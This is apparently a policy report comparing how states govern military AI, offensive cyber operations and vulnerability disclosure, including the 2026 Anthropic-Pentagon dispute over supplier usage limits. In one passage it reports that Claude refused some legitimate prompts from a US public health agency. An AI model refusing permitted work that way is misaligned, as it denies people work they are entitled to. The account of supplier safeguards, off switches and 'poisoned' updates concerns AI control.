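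China appears to define a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features, so a designer could avoid the category by adding a way to call off the attack. The fourth feature, an inability to distinguish military targets from civilians, narrows the category further because existing law already forbids such weapons. China can therefore support a ban on the weapons in this category without giving up much that its own forces would want.

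China's 2021 position paper on military AI urges states to be prudent, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to keep weapons under human control. China's November 2025 arms control white paper takes a similar position. Both documents are mostly about how all states should behave, and neither specifies which Chinese official must approve an autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, or what happens to a commander who fields one without permission. China may well have internal rules on these matters, but it has not published them.

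Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for the development and use of weapons with AI in 2022. Foreigners know it mainly from Russia's papers for the UN, in which Russia stresses compliance with existing law and human responsibility, and leaves each state to choose its means of control. In a 2019 paper, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. This definition arguably excludes the loitering munitions that Russia uses most in Ukraine, since drones that destroy themselves on impact could count as ordnance.

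The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that Russia was thought to be using Lancet drones for autonomous strikes, but that the extent of human involvement was unclear. Cole and Wilkinson cite a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war. Even if that account is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the drone's users were breaking or following a Russian rule.

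### Israel's statements and the reporting on Lavender

Israel has not published a comprehensive policy on autonomous weapons or military AI. It relies on the law of armed conflict and on legal advice inside the armed forces, and it says that people make the decisions. Much of the public debate concerns Lavender, a tool that marks people as suspected militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army's AI tool Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the Gaza war. The officers said the army knew the tool was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

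The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Cole and Wilkinson note that a 2026 documentary has revived the allegations, which Israel still rejects.

The two accounts conflict on how carefully people checked, but not on whether a person approved the strikes. The case is important for other countries' policies because a rule that only requires a human decision would allow an officer to spend 20 seconds or an hour on it. Distinguishing between the two would require a further rule on evidence, time or the number of cases per shift.

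### India, Japan and Australia

In October 2024, India launched a framework for evaluating "trustworthy" military AI. It gives developers and testers criteria such as reliability, safety and transparency. It helps officials judge whether a system works, but does not rule out building any type of weapon.

Japan's government has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. In June 2025, its defence ministry issued guidelines that apply this policy to research and development. Officials first classify equipment that uses AI as high or low risk. High-risk projects then undergo a legal and policy review and a technical review, and the ministry will not proceed with a weapon that fails. This check comes earlier than in the United States, where a military service can build prototypes before it needs senior approval. But the guidelines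 cover only equipment under development, not how troops later use it.

Australia prefers to describe its approach as a "system of control". Its 2019 paper for the UN talks set out checks that run from law and design, through testing, training and mission orders, to an evaluation after use. The approach has no single point at which a person must approve an attack. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the country's position at the UN as permissive in form, and notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in 2025. Terms vary within Australia. The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* defines autonomous systems as intelligent machines that can operate without human intervention and make independent decisions, which covers much more than weapons.

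### Why European AI law leaves out armies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law in all 27 member states, but Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies.

The preamble gives two reasons. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty. Defence policy has its own procedures, and the preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force.

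The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, had even less scope to regulate military AI, because its 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. Its AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, therefore excludes defence too. Britain, Israel and the United States signed the convention that year, but it does not cover their military AI.

A company might make software that identifies people in drone footage. If it sells the software to border guards, the AI Act treats it as high-risk and requires risk management, records and human oversight. None of those duties apply to a version made only for an army, even if the army uses it to find people to attack.

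Despite this gap, the law of armed conflict still governs the attack, and human rights law may apply as well. But these laws do not replace the AI Act's routine paperwork, which can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Military systems depend on the national policies described above for that safeguard. If the army lends its software to the police, the AI Act applies to that use.

The EU regulates one aspect of autonomous weapons, their funding from the EU budget. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people. The ban is binding, but member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

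### The policies side by side

| State | What the policy covers | What it rules out | Who approves | What is public | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nearly all defence AI | Weapons without "context-appropriate" involvement | Depends on the risk rating | Main rules and some minutes, but not the risk toolkit | Binds ministry staff |
| France | Lethal weapons with autonomy | Weapons that can rewrite their own rules | The ministry; the ethics committee advises | The committee's opinion | Ministerial policy |
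| China | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Weapons with all five features | Not public | Position papers, white paper | Political statements |
| Russia | Weapons with AI | No clear category | Not public | Papers for the UN | Internal policy |
| Israel | No comprehensive public policy | Only what existing law forbids | Commanders, with legal advice | Statements and denials | Existing law and orders |
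| India | Testing of military AI | No type of weapon | Few details public | Outline of the framework | Guidance |
| Japan | Development of equipment with AI | Lethal weapons without human involvement | Ministry reviewers | Guidelines | Ministry guidelines |
| Australia | Weapons throughout their service life | Only what existing law forbids | Different officials at each stage | Description of the controls | Mostly policy |

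### The same drone under different rules

Much of this language sounds alike, so it is easier to compare when applied to one weapon. For example, an officer might send a drone to circle a marked area of open country for up to twenty minutes and attack the first vehicle it recognises as a tank. Nobody approves the attack, but the officer can call it off.

The drone is autonomous under the American directive and needs senior approval, but no rule forbids it. Britain could count the officer's limits as human involvement. The drone is only partly autonomous under the French committee's definitions, because it cannot change its rules. It falls outside China's unacceptable category because the officer can stop it, and it may fall outside Russia's definition if it counts as ordnance. Each government could field this drone and still say its weapons remain under human control.

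The policies would forbid the drone if its software could extend the search area or add new kinds of target on its own. Few commanders want a weapon that can change its own orders, so the clearest prohibitions, those of France and China, apply to machines that armies have good military reasons to avoid anyway. Limits on the size of the search area, the length of the search and the number of non-military vehicles nearby matter more for civilians, but the published policies mostly leave these to reviewers and commanders.

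The similar wording still gives diplomats phrases that many governments can accept, and a promise of human responsibility makes it harder for a state to blame the machine afterwards. But similar wording is poor evidence that two armies would refuse the same weapon.

### What outsiders can learn about practice

A published rule is also weak evidence of what troops do. Britain publishes its procedures but not which systems it has approved or rejected. Israel publishes little about its rules, yet the public knows a good deal about its disputed use of Lavender because officers spoke to journalists and the military felt obliged to reply.

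Researchers studying China and Russia have to rely on purchase notices, military journals, displays at arms fairs and, in Russia's case, wreckage from Ukraine. But the parts of a wrecked drone rarely show whether an operator approved its last target, and a purchase notice for target-recognition software does not reveal what orders its users will receive.

Reporters and independent investigators have much less freedom to examine the armed forces in China and Russia than in Britain, so a lack of reported abuses by Chinese or Russian forces does not show whether they follow their own principles.

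## Who controls offensive cyber operations at home?

National rules matter more for cyber operations than for most weapons, because no treaty limits cyber weapons and the UN's norms are voluntary. In the United States, the defense secretary can approve many operations without asking the White House each time, and Congress usually hears about them afterwards. Britain has published general principles for cyber operations, and Germany's constitution sets tighter limits on its armed forces. The rules in all three countries mostly determine who decides and who must be told, and they rule out few targets or tools.

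Secrecy also leaves control to national authorities, because foreign governments have little chance of checking what a state does in cyberspace. The state's own lawyers, commanders and legislators can at least ask about its operations.

### From the White House to the Pentagon

The Obama administration wrote the first known White House rules in 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Lin (2022) recounts in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* that the directive required consensus among several departments, including Defense and State. PPD-20 is still classified, but Edward Snowden leaked the text in 2013. Under the directive, only the president could approve operations likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States.

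Critics said this process delayed operations unnecessarily, while supporters thought it made officials consider all the possible repercussions, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, later wrote that he had found approvals "frozen solid". Borghard and Lonergan, two researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, describe an organisational argument that once Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018, its commander should have powers comparable to those of other commanders.

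In August 2018 President Trump revoked PPD-20 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains secret. According to Lin, it reportedly allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Whoever holds the delegated authority can make decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. Some decisions stay with the president, but the public does not know which. MeriTalk reported that Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year.

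According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the military used the new powers in 2018 to cut internet access at a Russian "troll farm" known for spreading disinformation, and later against Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. The State Department objected that NSPM-13 put military priorities above those of civilian agencies. One of its concerns was operations that pass through computers in a third country, possibly a friendly one whose government has not been told. Corn, a former Cyber Command lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*, replied that the Pentagon checks the legality of every proposed operation, and that sending each case back to the White House would undermine the delegation of authority.

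The Biden administration kept the delegation but changed how disputes were handled. Under the 2018 rules, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without giving a reason and without the White House knowing. Under the change planned in 2022, as Lin describes it, the Pentagon would have to tell both why it was going ahead. Lin thinks presidents should decide only on operations with strategic effects, such as any that might affect an enemy's nuclear command system. That would be a sensible division, since a cyber operation can have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how the attacker designs it. Lin also thinks the government should publish examples of operations that do and don't need a president's decision, but no such list is public.

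The second Trump administration has moved further towards routine use of offensive cyber operations. In December 2025 the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), but by early December 2026 there was no clear public sign of a replacement. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) interprets the March 2026 national strategy as treating offensive operations as an everyday tool of government, and as continuing a trend that began in 2018. In May 2026 the president's counterterrorism strategy listed offensive cyber operations among its responses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026).

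The Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, Sutton (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in April that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". US law separates policy from operations. The assistant secretary supervises cyber policy and directs Cyber Command on matters such as readiness, equipment and civilian staff, but orders for operations go through the military chain of command. The assistant secretary therefore has no independent authority to stop a US cyberattack.

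### Military activity or covert action

Secret operations that look identical to the target can fall under different American laws, depending on who carries them out. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the American role becoming apparent. The president must sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only a few congressional leaders, or tell Congress later and explain the delay.

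The definition excludes "traditional" military activities, and for years lawyers argued over whether secret cyberattacks counted as traditional. Congress answered the question in 2018. Section 394 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, treats a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity, even where there is no fighting. Such an operation needs no finding, and either the president or the defense secretary can authorise it. The secretary must cover it in a quarterly briefing to the congressional defence committees.

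Section 395 adds a faster notice for "sensitive" operations. The secretary must inform the same committees in writing within 48 hours after the operation. According to the U.S. Code, an operation is sensitive if it meets all of these conditions:

- the armed forces carry it out
- they intend it to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation, or on a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities
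- officials rate at least one of several risks as medium or high, including side effects, loss of intelligence, political retaliation and unwanted detection, or the secretary decides that the operation should count anyway

Section 396 requires the secretary to send the committees the combined results, each quarter, of legal reviews of cyber capabilities that the military intends to use as weapons, and to report within 48 hours when forces use an approved capability as a weapon. This goes further than most countries' rules on legal reviews, since few governments tell even their own parliaments the results. But because the results are combined, the committees may not see the lawyers' reasoning on a particular tool, and the secretary has to report only on tools that the military considers weapons.

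Suppose Cyber Command breaks into the network of a naval port in a country the United States is not fighting, and plants code that can stop the port's cranes. Eight months later, it uses the code to shut the cranes down for a day. Planting the code needs no presidential finding, and the committees should hear of it at the next quarterly briefing. This step probably does not trigger the 48-hour notice, because the code has not yet had any effect. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali 2019) argued that an earlier version of section 395 would do nothing to improve oversight of operations like this one, which prepare for a later attack.

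Shutting down the cranes requires notice to Congress within two days if officials think a risk such as retaliation is at least moderately likely. If they rate every risk as low, the notice is optional, so the people who planned the operation influence whether Congress hears of it within two days or a few months. If the president gives the same job to the CIA, it requires a finding, and the intelligence committees will normally know about it before the cranes stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* describes the same difference for secret operations in general.

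### Companies as attackers

In August 2026 Trump added a way to authorise operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders officials to set up a programme in which vetted American companies break into these groups' computers, spy on them and disrupt them. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company that accidentally hits an American's computer must stop at once and report it.

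The companies can carry out attacks only for the government and under its supervision. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), notes that the memorandum does not permit "hacking back", in which a victim retaliates against the intruder.

Still, it may be hard to distinguish criminals from governments. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government, or wholly directed by one, unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is. Some hackers work for a state and, in their off hours, for themselves. A company could therefore attack a group that a rival government regards as its own, and that government might respond as if the US military had carried out the attack.

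| | Military operation | Covert action | Company programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | President or defense secretary, or an official to whom they delegate | President, by written finding | Directors from Justice and Homeland Security |
| When Congress hears | Within 48 hours afterwards if "sensitive", otherwise at a quarterly briefing | Normally before it starts | The public text sets no duty to tell Congress |
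| Which committees | Defence committees | Intelligence committees | None named |

The empty space in the last column is a weakness in the programme. Sections 394 to 396 bind the defense secretary but not the Justice Department. The covert action law exempts "traditional law enforcement activities", and the government could argue that the new operations qualify, although it has little history of paying companies to disable computers abroad. The directors' first report is due in February 2027, but it goes to two White House officials. Congress can still ask questions and control the funding.

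The programme may also turn out to be small. The operating procedures were due in October. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) found that the memorandum left out details that would determine whether it worked. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects the companies able to act on a large scale not to take part because the legal and operational risks are poorly defined.

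### To fix a flaw or keep it

A government that finds a software flaw unknown to its maker can report it or keep it secret. Reporting it makes everyone who installs the repair safer, including the government's own offices. Keeping it secret lets the government use it to spy or attack, but criminals and rivals may find it too. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), named for the "equities", or interests, that different agencies have in the outcome. The government set up the process around 2010 and published its rules in 2017.

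An agency that finds or buys a flaw submits it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the secretariat for the process, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Only newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known qualify. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a board with members from ten bodies: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

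The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and considers whether there is another way to get the same result. It also considers the effect on American companies and allies. It can choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

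Agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can exempt a flaw from the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to open the iPhone of a gunman from an attack in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had never bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid review by buying access to a device without buying the details of the flaw used to open it.

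A case from the following year shows the harm a secret flaw can cause. For years the NSA had used a tool that exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows, and it told Microsoft about the weakness only after it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The NSA's warning helped those who had installed the repair, but many had not.

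The VEP is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. Congress has done no more than require reports on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws disclosed to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new, and 10 were cases from earlier years that the government had reconsidered, so the yearly review sometimes changes the result. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been fixed.

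The count of 39 disclosed flaws does not show how many the government kept, so it cannot show whether the government prefers repairing flaws to keeping them. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but nobody outside could check this, and a few very useful flaws can matter more than many minor ones. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that Congress also receives a classified count of flaws that agencies excluded from review. The law called for public figures going back to 2018, but when the article appeared, the office had released only those for 2023.

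### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that make or supply network products to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication of a flaw before a repair is available, and forbid people to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

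The government can use early reports to protect Chinese networks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody has used yet, which are the most valuable to an attacker. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports can pass from the industry ministry to bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This gives Chinese spies an opportunity to use the reports, though outsiders can rarely prove that a particular attack began with one.

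The authorities do enforce the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used in a vast number of systems, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. This was normal practice, but the ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Under the VEP, American agencies decide what to do with software flaws they have found or bought, and most companies have no duty to give them any. By contrast, the Chinese rule has suppliers across the country's market report flaws in foreign and domestic software to the state, and no published process requires the state to weigh disclosure against use.

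### When AI finds flaws by the hundred

In 2026 AI systems began to find flaws much faster than a committee of ten agencies can discuss them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. That is about seven times the number the entire US government disclosed in 2023. Many may have been minor, since only three warranted their own entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but a reviewer still has to look at each flaw to判断 whether it is minor.

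AI systems can also find security flaws at low cost. HackerOne, which sells vulnerability testing, describes in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) a competition in which the winning AI systems found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was $152 per task. All seven finalists' systems are open source, so governments and criminals can use them too.

This weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of a private stock of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, a government could expect about 84 percent of its flaws to remain unknown to others after three years. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 50 percent a year, only about 13 percent would remain unknown. Any large increase would make a secret flaw less useful and more dangerous to keep. An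 agency that can easily find a replacement also loses less by disclosing a flaw.

However, disclosing software flaws protects people only when someone writes a patch and users install it. A small team of volunteers who receive 300 reports in a week may take months to fix the flaws, and attackers can study each patch to learn what it fixes. Disclosing everything at once could therefore help attackers more than users for a while. Agencies would need to report the most dangerous flaws first and perhaps include a suggested patch.

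The VEP could handle a large number of flaws by disclosing most of them automatically and having the board review only the few that an agency asks to keep secret. The agency would have to justify secrecy within a fixed time. This would let the board focus on the hard cases, but it would also depend on the agency that found the flaws to sort them honestly. The Chinese rule needs no such change, because it requires every flaw to be handed over, however many there are.

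Faster tools will strain the other American rules too. Sutton wants AI to take over lower-risk cyber tasks so specialists can concentrate on difficult ones. If an AI system writes a new attack program for each target, lawyers will have to decide whether each program is a new capability that needs review or a variation on one they have already approved. The memorandum on criminal groups requires two officials to review every operation, and it also requires the programme to use automation to "streamline" its work. As the number of proposals grows, the officials will be tempted to approve them after only a brief look.

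### Britain's principles and Germany's parliament

Britain's National Cyber Force, which brings together the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and others, published an account of its work in April 2023. The force promises that its operations will be accountable, precise and calibrated. This means that they follow British and international law and have ministers' approval, that they aim at particular targets, and that planners assess their effects and the risk of escalation. The force says it often tries to make opponents distrust their own information or equipment instead of destroying it.

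The document is more open than comparable documents from most countries, but it names no permitted or forbidden targets. An outsider cannot tell from the word "calibrated" whether a particular operation broke the rules. Some British hacking requires a warrant approved by both a minister and an independent judicial commissioner. Other operations abroad can go ahead with only a minister's authorisation.

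Britain's Parliament has no equivalent of the American 48-hour notice. Its Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material, but by law it can usually examine an operation only if the operation is over and of significant national interest. The exceptions are when the government asks it to or volunteers the information. Britain has a clearer starting position on software flaws. GCHQ announced in 2018 that it would disclose the flaws it finds unless there is an overriding reason to keep them secret, and it gives its defensive branch, the National Cyber Security Centre, a senior role in the decision.

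Germany limits its armed forces more strictly. Apart from defence, they may act only where the constitution expressly permits it. Since a 1994 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, the government has needed the Bundestag's consent for armed deployments abroad, normally in advance. Under a 2005 law, the request must state the mission, the area, the number of troops, the duration and the cost. The government accepts that military cyber operations are subject to the same legal conditions as other uses of force.

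These rules fit poorly with a secret cyber operation run from Germany. Nobody is deployed abroad, and a public request that named the target would warn it. German lawyers therefore disagree about when a purely digital attack needs a Bundestag vote. In 2016 *Der Spiegel* reported that a military unit had broken into an Afghan mobile phone network the year before to help find a kidnapped German aid worker. The case left open whether the Bundestag's existing mandate for Afghanistan covered such an operation.

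Outside the armed forces, the limits are partly political and have begun to loosen. The coalition that took office in 2021 rejected "hackbacks" in principle. Its successor promised in 2025 to expand "active cyber defence" as far as the constitution allows. The constitution leaves most police work to the federal states, so a federal agency may need an amendment before it can disable an attacker's computers abroad.

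### What the rules have restrained

Legal uncertainty has sometimes restrained the United States more clearly than any rule. In 2011 American officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences and decided against it, the *New York Times* reported. They feared setting a precedent for Russia and China, doubted that they could prepare the attack in time, and could not settle whether the president could proceed without telling Congress. Congress has since affirmed the military's authority to conduct cyber operations and required notice afterwards, which keeps legislators better informed but also removes one reason for officials to hesitate.

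PPD-20 probably also prevented or delayed some operations, since both its critics and its supporters thought it slowed decisions. Cyber Command became busier after the repeal. Its commander told the Senate in 2021 that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. The new rules made this easier, but they were not the only cause, because the command had also grown and countering foreign interference had become a higher priority.

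Nobody outside government can count the operations that officials refused, the notices that Congress received or the software flaws that agencies kept secret. The public mostly hears about operations that a government wants to reveal or that someone leaks. Nextgov/FCW notes that the American strategy of May 2026 followed public acknowledgements of cyber operations linked to military action. More such announcements could mean that the United States is attacking more often, or only that it is more willing to disclose its attacks.

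## Can suppliers and export licences limit how militaries use AI?

A company can limit by contract how a military uses its AI, but the limit rarely holds once the military can get similar software elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon moved to exclude the company and signed agreements with its rivals. Export licences let a government set terms for foreign armies, but these terms are also less effective when the armies can buy from other countries. The United States once refused to sell large armed drones to almost anyone, then loosened its policy as other countries sold theirs.

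### How a supplier's limits work

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to identify people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018. That June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and Maven grew into the system that now marks possible targets for American forces.

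A supplier that continues to supply a military has several ways to limit how its AI is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three that Anthropic uses. The company trains its models to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

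These limits were weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Its safeguard recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and it could not block anything. The bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or monitor how the Pentagon used the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a customer or a leak.

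A model trained to refuse certain requests does so even when no one is monitoring its use, but it can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

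American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 order gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, according to ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic*.

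In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for limiting the use of AI in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that today's models are too unreliable to power them. Amodei accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. Amodei objected to mass surveillance even if the models worked well, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

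Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies' production for national defence. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company as a danger and its product as essential.

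On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks.

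The formal letter arrived on 4 March. It was based on a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote the memo. On the day the letter arrived, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to actions taken under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in California on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures challenged there later that month, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according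 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of title 10, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a "supply chain risk"? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, by retaliating against criticism | No |
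| Did it deny the company a fair procedure? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and the ban on contractors' dealings are unlawful | The exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government's lawyers had stopped arguing that it could, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin saw no evidence for this, and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

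The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, which covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier can count as a risk without a bad motive. It also thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against covert sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

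The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, because losing a tool in the middle of a campaign harms troops equally whatever the supplier's motive. But if a supplier states a restriction openly, the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The majority's reading also allows it to label the supplier a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now expose any contractor to exclusion.

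Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it may not bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

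### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the order against Anthropic. The agreement's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where existing rules require human control. By OpenAI's account, it provides its models only through the cloud, decides which safety software runs with them, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI therefore has weaker written limits than Anthropic wanted, but more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

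Press reports suggest that xAI and Google also accepted lawful-use terms for classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Few of the terms are public, so it is hard to tell whether any of the eight negotiated limits beyond existing law.

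### NSPM-11 forbids a supplier's off switch

In June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy through the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can use contract clauses "or other means" to achieve this.

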